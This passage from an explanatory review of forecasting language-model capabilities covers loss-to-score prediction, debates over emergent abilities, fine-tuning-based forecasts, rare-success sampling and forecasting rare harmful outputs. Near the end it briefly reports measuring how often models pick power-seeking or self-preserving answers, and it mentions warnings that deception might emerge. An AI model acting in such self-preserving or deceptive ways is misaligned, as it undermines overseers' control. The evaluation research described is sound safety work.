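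The pattern also depends on how researchers run the test. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with those of another group, Magnusson and colleagues, on ten tests that both groups had used. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one set of results and followed a clean curve in the other, but the two groups had used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's models covered a narrow range of losses and showed no trend, while Gadre's more varied models did show one. So at least some of the irregularity comes from the test or the sample of models, and better experiments could remove it.

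The curve also depends on the text used to measure the loss, which is a harder problem. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web pages from C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better. This is probably because RedPajama contains a good deal of code. Training on code makes a model better at predicting code but does little for conversation, so a C4 model that predicts code equally well is probably better at English. The same problem underlies Toby Ord's objection to OpenAI's loss record, which covers only code.

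### Why the wrong answers matter

Schaeffer and colleagues identified one mechanism behind the trouble with multiple-choice tests. They followed the calculation of a score step by step, in five families of models and on twelve benchmarks, and checked how closely each question's result tracked training compute. On ARC-Challenge, which was typical, it went as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. For about 90% of the questions, this number had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
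2. Convert the logarithm into a plain probability. This keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations do not change.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed answers, which gives the correct answer's share. Now only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75.
4. Mark the question as right if the correct answer has the largest share. The correlations fell further.

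Most of the damage occurs when the wrong answers enter the calculation. Consider one question with four possible answers and three models, with invented probabilities:

| Model | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Correct answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | Right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.40 | Wrong |
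| Large | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Right |

The probability of the correct answer doubles from each model to the next, so the loss on it falls by 0.69 nats each time. But training has also raised the medium model's probability for wrong answer A, enough that it picks A. The small and medium models give the correct answer the same share, 0.40, yet only the small model gets the question right. Someone who tracked only the loss on the correct answer would see smooth progress and could not foresee the medium model's failure.

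Averaging over many questions does not fully solve this. Accuracy depends on how often a single wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, which can't be determined from the average probability of wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the shares, but it depends on the wrong answers too and was no more predictable than the shares. They suggest fitting a separate curve to every wrong answer on every question. Wrong answers tend to gain probability along with correct ones as compute grows, but for the same probability of the correct answer, the probability of a wrong answer often varies by several orders of magnitude.

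Bhagia and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, a task loss that takes the wrong answers into account. As expected from the mechanism, this made predictions of the score from the loss somewhat more accurate. On average the new loss was about as predictable as the original, but on MMLU and ARC-Challenge the predicted loss was off by 4 to 5%. The final forecasts for MMLU had been within one point and were now off by 9 and 10 points. Large differences in score also corresponded to very small differences in the new loss. For example, PIQA has two answers per question, so a model that cannot tell them apart has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, but a model with a loss of 0.65 already scored 83%.

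The original task loss predicted MMLU scores almost perfectly even though it leaves out the wrong answers, so the mechanism does not make every score unpredictable. Among models trained in similar ways, the probabilities given to wrong answers may vary regularly enough for the total score on a large test to follow a curve, even when scores on single questions do not.

### Predicting the score without the loss

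If errors build up over two steps, an obvious alternative is to predict the score from compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. Halving the logarithm of a number means taking the square root of the number, so Q would rise from 4% to 20%, then to 45%, 67% and 82%, with each tenfold increase in compute. The formula thus produces an S-shaped rise with only two constants to fit.

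Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on larger ones. Its average error was 2% of the true score, compared with 6 to 7% for two-step methods, even though the two-step methods had sometimes fitted the small models better. In a separate comparison across all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%. It was least accurate on harder benchmarks, with errors of about 10% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13% on the programming test LBPP.

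Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Their one-step forecast missed by more than 30 points on average. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a formula with seven constants to only 16 finished models, and such a fit can be badly wrong outside its range. Krajewski and colleagues used a simpler formula and more training runs. They also extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute of the fitted runs, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in their fit. Nobody has shown that the direct formula would remain more accurate when extrapolated that far.

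OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance directly. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it extrapolated the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The overall trend was smooth, although larger models did worse on some individual problems.

A direct formula still requires a fixed way of giving the test, because a model that first sees a few worked examples scores higher with no change in its training. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds prompt length to the formula. When fitted to versions of two Llama 2 models, the formula predicted the largest Llama 2 model's scores on arithmetic, common sense and translation to within about 3 points. But Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scored 26 points higher on common sense than the formula predicted.

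### Getting more out of the loss

Other researchers keep the loss but object to averaging it. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same text and found that equal compute led to different scores on some tests. Released models with the same average loss also scored differently. Their solution is to weight the tokens, so that a token which reveals something about mathematical ability, for instance, counts for more in a forecast of a mathematics score:

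Weighted loss = −(1/N) × Σ wᵢ × ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

N is the length of the text in characters, and wᵢ is the weight of each token. A language model with an added scoring layer assigns the weights. Training alternates between fitting a sigmoid from the weighted loss to the known scores of existing models and adjusting the weights to reduce the remaining error. On six benchmarks the average squared error was around 0.001, or a typical miss of about 3 points. The method is weak for safety purposes because it learns the weights from differences in known scores, and if no existing model has an ability, there are no differences to learn from.

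In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast test scores instead of using a fixed formula. They used data from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text. For a new run, the network takes the test scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text, and it predicts the later scores. Its average error over 66 tests was 1.99 points. A sigmoid based on average loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have.

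About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network that took the earlier scores as input, and 10% from the token probabilities. When Hu and colleagues replaced the token probabilities with their average, the network did no better than with the earlier scores alone. The average loss may therefore add little to a forecast that already uses the trend in earlier scores.

The network also estimates its own uncertainty. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so they were only slightly too narrow. It also worked on other families of models, including models with up to 12 billion parameters, about twelve times the size of the largest model it was trained on. But it cannot forecast a model's score until a fifth of that model's training is over, which is later than a forecast from planned compute but earlier than a test of the finished model.

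### The limits of the evidence

Apart from GPT-4 and Llama 3, the models in these experiments are small by current standards. Krajewski and colleagues' largest model had 17 billion parameters. The ladder's largest target model had 32 billion and was trained with 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than Llama 3. Most of the experiments also hold the training recipe fixed. Hu and colleagues and Ge and colleagues are the main exceptions, and both found that simple curves based on average loss do worse when the data or the design changes. Gadre and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues say that they left out post-training.

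The tests are mostly multiple-choice, and even among these, the answer format affects whether small models' results can be used to forecast a large model's score. In the ladder's tests, the answer with the lowest loss counted as the model's choice, which works for small models. When the prompt lists the options and the model has to name a letter, small models only guess. In that format, Bhagia and colleagues could forecast the MMLU score only by using results from the first quarter or half of the large model's own training run.

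Breaking into a computer network is even less like this kind of test, because it has no list of options and many different sequences of actions could succeed. Researchers therefore have no single correct answer whose probability they could track. Direct prediction avoids that problem, but it requires models that already succeed some of the time. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because those results were too erratic to fit. The training text also matters. When they trained models with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance, so a curve fitted to those models could not have predicted what a different mixture of text could produce with the same compute.

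## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make them look sudden?

Some sudden jumps in ability disappear when researchers give partial credit, and others remain. The difference matters to forecasters because when every small model scores zero on a hacking test, the ability could be several generations away or could arrive with the next model. The October 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested.

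### The 2022 definition

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They took the idea from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different". On a chart of scores against training compute, an emergent ability looks like a flat line at chance level followed by a climb, so anyone who extends the flat line gets the wrong forecast. They collected examples from published results, including these:

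| Ability | Model | Training compute where it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often believe something false | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

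An appendix extends the list to 137 abilities, by the count in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the subject.

The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on the test in the last row. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times the compute, and it beat chance. The chance-level score from the best model at the time was therefore poor evidence that the method had reached its limit.

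The amount of compute at which an ability appears varies between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tests where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to chance, although both were larger and had used more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A jump can also occur without new training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step.

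Wei and colleagues warned that risks such as inadvertent deception and harmful content could emerge in the same way. They also anticipated the main objection to their charts, that slow improvement can look like a jump when a test gives credit only for a perfect answer. On six of the tests, the loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models whose scores had not moved. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tests, which have no long answer to get exactly right. They also could not tell from the falling loss at what scale the scores would begin to rise.

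### The case that scoring creates the jump

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a theory and tested it. (Schaeffer also led the 2024 study of multiple-choice scores described in the previous section.) Suppose that the loss per token, L, falls along a power law as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−L), which then rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has k tokens, the test requires all of them to be right, and errors are independent, then

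Accuracy ≈ p^k

The expected number of wrong tokens is only k(1 − p), a straight line in p. With an answer of five tokens, the two scores look like this:

| Chance of each token being right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.40 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.60 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The same models' abilities seem to appear suddenly in the middle column but not in the right-hand column. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.03% will almost always score zero on 100 questions. Testing too few large models also exaggerates it, because a steep climb looks like a leap when there are no data points in the middle.

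Schaeffer and colleagues first checked this on arithmetic. They asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and to add four-digit numbers. All-or-nothing accuracy on the longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved steadily with model size. When they then tested the models on many more questions, even the smallest had above-chance accuracy.

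Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that was the source of many of the claimed jumps. A real jump should appear under any reasonable score. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scores showed possible jumps, and two scores, exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps Wei had identified by hand. BIG-Bench often applies several scores to the same test, which makes that share more meaningful than it would be if most tests used only those two. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which gives partial credit, the jumps disappeared.

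At least 220 tests, with about 40 scores for each and about 10 families of models, give some 88,000 combinations, and a few of them will look like jumps through noise alone.

The last experiment in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" created jumps on purpose by changing the scoring. The researchers used image models because they knew of no reports of sudden abilities in them. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

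These experiments prove that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced all the published jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### A turning point that partial credit did not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and nearly 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on 12 datasets.

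On each dataset, the three models' results fell on a single curve. A small model trained for a long time scored the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, trained from scratch on different amounts of text, followed the same curves. The result depends on keeping the training text fixed, since Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on different text can score differently at the same loss.

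Scores improved from the start on eight of the datasets. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exams), GSM8K (a set of mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues think scores on these four stayed flat at first because the questions are harder, since RACE, a reading test with a format similar to MMLU's, showed no flat stretch. The agreement on 2.2 is less remarkable than it would be across four unrelated datasets, because two are exam collections and the other two contain the same problems in different languages.

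They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with partial credit. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same loss and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement doesn't reflect any knowledge of the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is right equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve without the model learning anything, and only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge.

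Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA charts and concluded that only the largest model had done better than guessing, so the jump remained. They had to assume how the charts had been normalised. Their correction seems right for multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic results, where small models gave fully correct answers more often than chance on the larger set of questions.

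Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. For a fixed amount of training text, the scaling law turns a loss threshold η into a minimum model size:

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model trained on that amount of text, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. As η approaches L∞, the required size grows without limit. If η is below L∞, no model is large enough, and reaching it would take more or better text. This would explain why the same ability can appear at very different sizes in different model families.

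The figure of 2.2 applies only to this tokenizer and this mixture of text, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't be used for another company's model. They found a bend in the curve, after which scores rose gradually. That gradual rise could be extrapolated, but neither the accuracy nor the probability of the right answer could have been used to predict the bend beforehand.

### Luck in training

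Charts of emergence usually show one training run at each model size. But training involves chance, because a random seed determines the model's initial parameters and often the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training hundreds of times with different seeds.

Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that nearly always failed and one of models that had learned a general method. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result switched from failure to success. On a similar counting task, results from one seed rose steadily with size, while results from another jumped. There was a real threshold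 between one layer and more, because single-layer models never learned to generalise. But some models succeeded at smaller sizes than the one where success became typical.

If three models of increasing size have a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of learning a skill, and a developer trains each of them once, the probability that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. The developer would then have no successes to base a forecast on, even though the smallest model could have learned the skill.

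Zhao and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, replacing exact match with the largest loss on any one token of the answer, which changes continuously. The successes and failures still formed separate clusters. In another experiment, they randomly reset the last layers of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of released language models, 80 times, then trained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, almost every copy failed. With 10%, the copies split into two clusters, and with more than 20% they all scored around chance or better. A version three times as large succeeded every time at 10%. The loss on the MMLU answers was also split, but the ordinary training loss formed one smooth cluster with no visible split.

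The evidence is weaker for large models than for the addition task. Resetting the last layers takes less compute than repeating all of pretraining but only approximates it, and the failed copies mostly failed because they didn't answer in the required format. These failures also suggest that the turning point in MMLU scores comes partly from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

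Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied complete pretraining runs from ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all of the models with 160 million parameters or more did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds. In the run they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

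Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. To continue a repeated sequence, a model needs some heads that look at the previous token and others that find and copy what came next the first time. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from a copy of the model saved just after the leap into one saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. The leap is hard to attribute to scoring, because the probability itself jumped and an identifiable change inside the model caused it. However, the models and tasks are very small, and the jump happens during a single training run, so the result doesn't establish that ability would also jump when plotted against model size.

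Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also found an abrupt change in the words produced by a 3.6-million-parameter model that its loss curve did not show. Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that predicting text consists of many small skills that a model learns one at a time, an idea that Schaeffer and colleagues consider very interesting. If so, individual skills could appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, because the loss would average over thousands of small jumps.

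### When only complete success counts

Partial credit helps a forecaster see progress, but someone who completes 29 of the 30 steps in making a virus does not have a virus, so the all-or-nothing score may be the relevant one for such a project. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues more generally that the dispute is partly about what a score means for real mastery of a task, as well as about the score's mathematical form.

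Consider a project of 30 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole project succeeds with probability p³⁰. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, which is ln 0.5 / ln p:

| Success per step | Success over 30 steps | Steps completed with a 50% chance |
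|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 14 |
| 0.98 | 55% | 34 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 69 |

The step from 0.95 to 0.98 looks like a minor improvement on an ordinary test, but here it takes the project from probable failure to probable success. Lower down, large improvements are invisible. At 0.80 per step the project succeeds about once in 800 attempts, so an evaluator who ran it 100 times would most likely see no successes at all. (Repeated sampling can serve as a finer measure, as the next section explains.)

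In this example, the success rate per step rises smoothly, and someone who measured it could calculate the success rate for the whole project. But the calculation magnifies errors. If the forecast is 97% per step and the true figure is 99%, the predicted success rate for the project is 40% instead of 74%.

The assumptions also matter more than the formula suggests. The following table keeps the average success on a first attempt at a step at 0.90 and changes one assumption at a time:

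| Assumption | Chance of completing 30 steps |
|---|---|
| One attempt, independent steps | 4% |
| One retry per step, when people notice half of the failures | 18% |
| Ten independent attempts at the whole project | 35% |
| Half of those who try succeed at 0.99 of steps and half at 0.81 | 37% |
| One retry per step, when people notice every failure | 74% |

Noticing failures helps a great deal, which is one reason hacking and laboratory work may differ. A program that crashes shows its error at once, whereas a contaminated cell culture may go unnoticed for days. The fourth row shows that an average can hide a few capable people. Uneven steps have the opposite effect, because the average overstates the chance of success. If 27 steps each succeed 99% of the time and three each succeed half the time, the average is 94%, which would suggest a 16% chance of completing the project, but the correct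 figure is 10%. If an expert can do the three hard steps as reliably as the rest, the chance rises to 74% with no change in the model.

AI systems depart from the simple formula as well. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one by one. Although the task needed no planning or outside knowledge, errors became more frequent as it went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering were largely free of it. The formula is therefore too optimistic for some systems, and it can be too pessimistic for a system that catches and repairs its mistakes.

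In a laboratory trial on a task that matters for safety, scoring by completion and scoring by individual steps gave different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on the completion rate. But for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group reached the step.

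The second result is weaker evidence than 21 independent wins would be, because people who get ahead early in a sequence tend to stay ahead. Still, a forecaster who looked only at completion would conclude that the models didn't help, and could be surprised if somewhat better models helped many people finish the last few steps. Few participants finished, even though they could retry as often as they liked. In the cloning task, the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and repeating an experiment doesn't help much if the instructions are wrong each time.

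### Choosing what to measure

The scoring argument explains much of the early evidence, especially on arithmetic, where finer measurements would have shown progress years before the models became reliable. It is less useful for forecasting a new ability. Du and colleagues tried the obvious finer measure on MMLU, the probability of the correct answer, but it was as flat as the accuracy, so any smooth precursor must have been something else.

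*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows that the amount of warning before an ability appears can depend heavily on which signal researchers monitor. In 30 very small transformers, the formation of one type of attention head gave a median of 975 training steps' warning before the ability to copy repeated text appeared. The best possible alarm based on training loss gave 50 steps' warning. Howe knew which type of head to watch because earlier researchers had worked out how models do this kind of copying, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model plans an attack on a network.

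Even with the right quantity, someone has to decide the value at which harm begins, because the curve doesn't show it. In the 30-step example, that threshold could be 0.98 for a person working alone with one chance, or 0.90 for a team that notices its failures and can try again. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the project and the people attempting it, which can't be learned by measuring the model.

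## Can an ability be detected before ordinary tests show it?

Researchers can sometimes detect an ability before ordinary tests show it, but so far only a short way ahead. Two techniques have forecast results for models trained with about two to four times the compute of the models tested, both on harmless tasks. Researchers have tried another technique on dangerous subject matter, but it forecasts how one existing model will behave over many more queries, not what the next model will be able to do.

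### Fine-tuning a weaker model

A model that scores at chance when it sees a few worked examples in its prompt may do better once someone fine-tunes it on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecast:

1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in pretraining, all of which score about chance when prompted.
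2. Fine-tune each copy on the task several times, with different amounts of data.
3. Plot the scores against pretraining loss. For each amount of data the line is flat and then climbs. With more data, the climb starts at a higher loss, which means in a weaker model.
4. Fit a curve to the way this starting point moves, and extend it down to the handful of examples that a prompt contains.

The fitted formulas are

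Score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B
E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which performance starts to improve. The other letters are fitted constants. Suppose k is 0.06, α is 1 and C is 1.70. Copies fine-tuned on 3,000 examples then start to improve at a loss of 2.18, and copies fine-tuned on 300 examples at 2.04. A model that sees only five examples in its prompt should start to improve at 1.80, a loss that none of the copies has reached.

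Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, which do learn the tasks. The predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four tests. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early the forecast would have worked. The right-hand columns below show this lead as time, using the growth rates from earlier sections (fourfold a year for compute, sixfold for algorithmic efficiency).

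| Test | Lead in compute | Months, if only compute grows | Months, if methods improve too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 | 6 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 | 5 |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 | 3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 | 2 |

The lead on GSM8K is less certain than it looks, because one forecast made with more data than the earliest successful one narrowly missed the 0.1-nat target. That target is also fairly loose. Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 models and APPS, a difficult programming test, and predicted that improvement would start 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 nats can therefore cancel much of a fourfold lead, although many of the actual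 errors were smaller.

Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because that would require a larger model trained on the same text as Llama 2. The APPS results do show that fine-tuning still shifts the point at which the ability appears on a harder task, where the largest model solved only 0.16% of the problems with prompting alone.

It is unclear why fine-tuning has this effect. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may fail for models designed or trained differently, and for agents, which must combine many skills that a few hundred examples of one task may not teach. All the copies used for a fit also come from one pretraining run. A different random seed might have moved the starting point, as it did in experiments by Baherwani and colleagues.

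### Counting very rare successes

A score of zero may only mean that there were too few attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries:

| Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will probably fail all of the first 100, but its success rate can be measured with 100,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023; not the Hu behind the neural-network forecaster described earlier) uses this fact in a method called PassUntil. The model attempts each problem until it has succeeded r times, and the score is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. Easy problems finish quickly, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to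 1 or 2 and stopped at 100,000 attempts. Using such a small r saves computation but makes the estimate rough. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the first success has a 26% chance of coming within 3,000 attempts and a 14% chance of taking more than 20,000.

They expected the success rate to follow

Success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. The formula follows from the scaling law for loss if the loss on every token of the answer falls as the same power of N. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted the same shape with compute in place of parameters. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of text, fitted the formula to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion:

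| Test | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% of the true value is the smallest of these four, and the largest is 19%. These forecasts used a separate curve for each problem, and for problems with too few successes they also used the loss on the correct answer. A single curve fitted to the average score gave errors of 9 to 21%.

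These forecasts are good, but only over a short distance. The 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. It still failed more than 99% of the time on two of the tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the curve stays accurate up to the point where the ability becomes useful.

On some tasks, the formula's forecasts from small models would be too low, which is the more dangerous error. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five, success rates rose faster with model size than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed even in 100,000 attempts. To explain the acceleration, Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain more than one mechanism for a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve with two mechanisms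 fit the results better, but it also had more constants to adjust. Having several steps in a task does not explain the acceleration, because the hardest step eventually limits the success rate and slows its growth.

PassUntil only works where guessing never succeeds, which rules out multiple-choice tests, and it needs a very accurate grader. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000 and the grader wrongly accepts 1 failure in 1,000, the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate. Hu and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with the Emoji Movie task, so they removed films whose titles are common words that a model could produce by accident.

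Cost is the other obstacle, since nobody can afford to run a task that lasts several hours 100,000 times. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore divided long tasks into milestones and started an AI agent ten times from each one. Ten failures at one milestone rule out only success rates above 31%, at 97.5% confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) takes a task with four milestones, on which two Gemini models had failed all 40 runs, and calculates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The limit is 185 attempts at single milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The same failures are therefore much less reassuring about an intruder who can save progress in a network.

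Even these figures depend on the assumptions that the agent does no better from a state it reaches by itself than from one the testers prepared, and that there is no other route to the goal. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks.

### Predicting the worst of many queries

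A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of those queries will be. Their forecast covers the same model receiving more queries, not later generations of models.

For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's response contains a particular harmful output. This probability can be informative even if the model never produces the output during testing. They then take the ten highest probabilities and fit the line

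−ln(−ln p) = s × ln n + t

Here p is the probability that one query in n exceeds, and s and t are fitted constants. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest values. In this invented example, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the line supplies the rest:

| One query in | has at least this chance of producing the harmful output |
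|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to get the harmful information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some much larger misses brought the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases. They also forecast, with smaller errors, how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

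Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full responses per query and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

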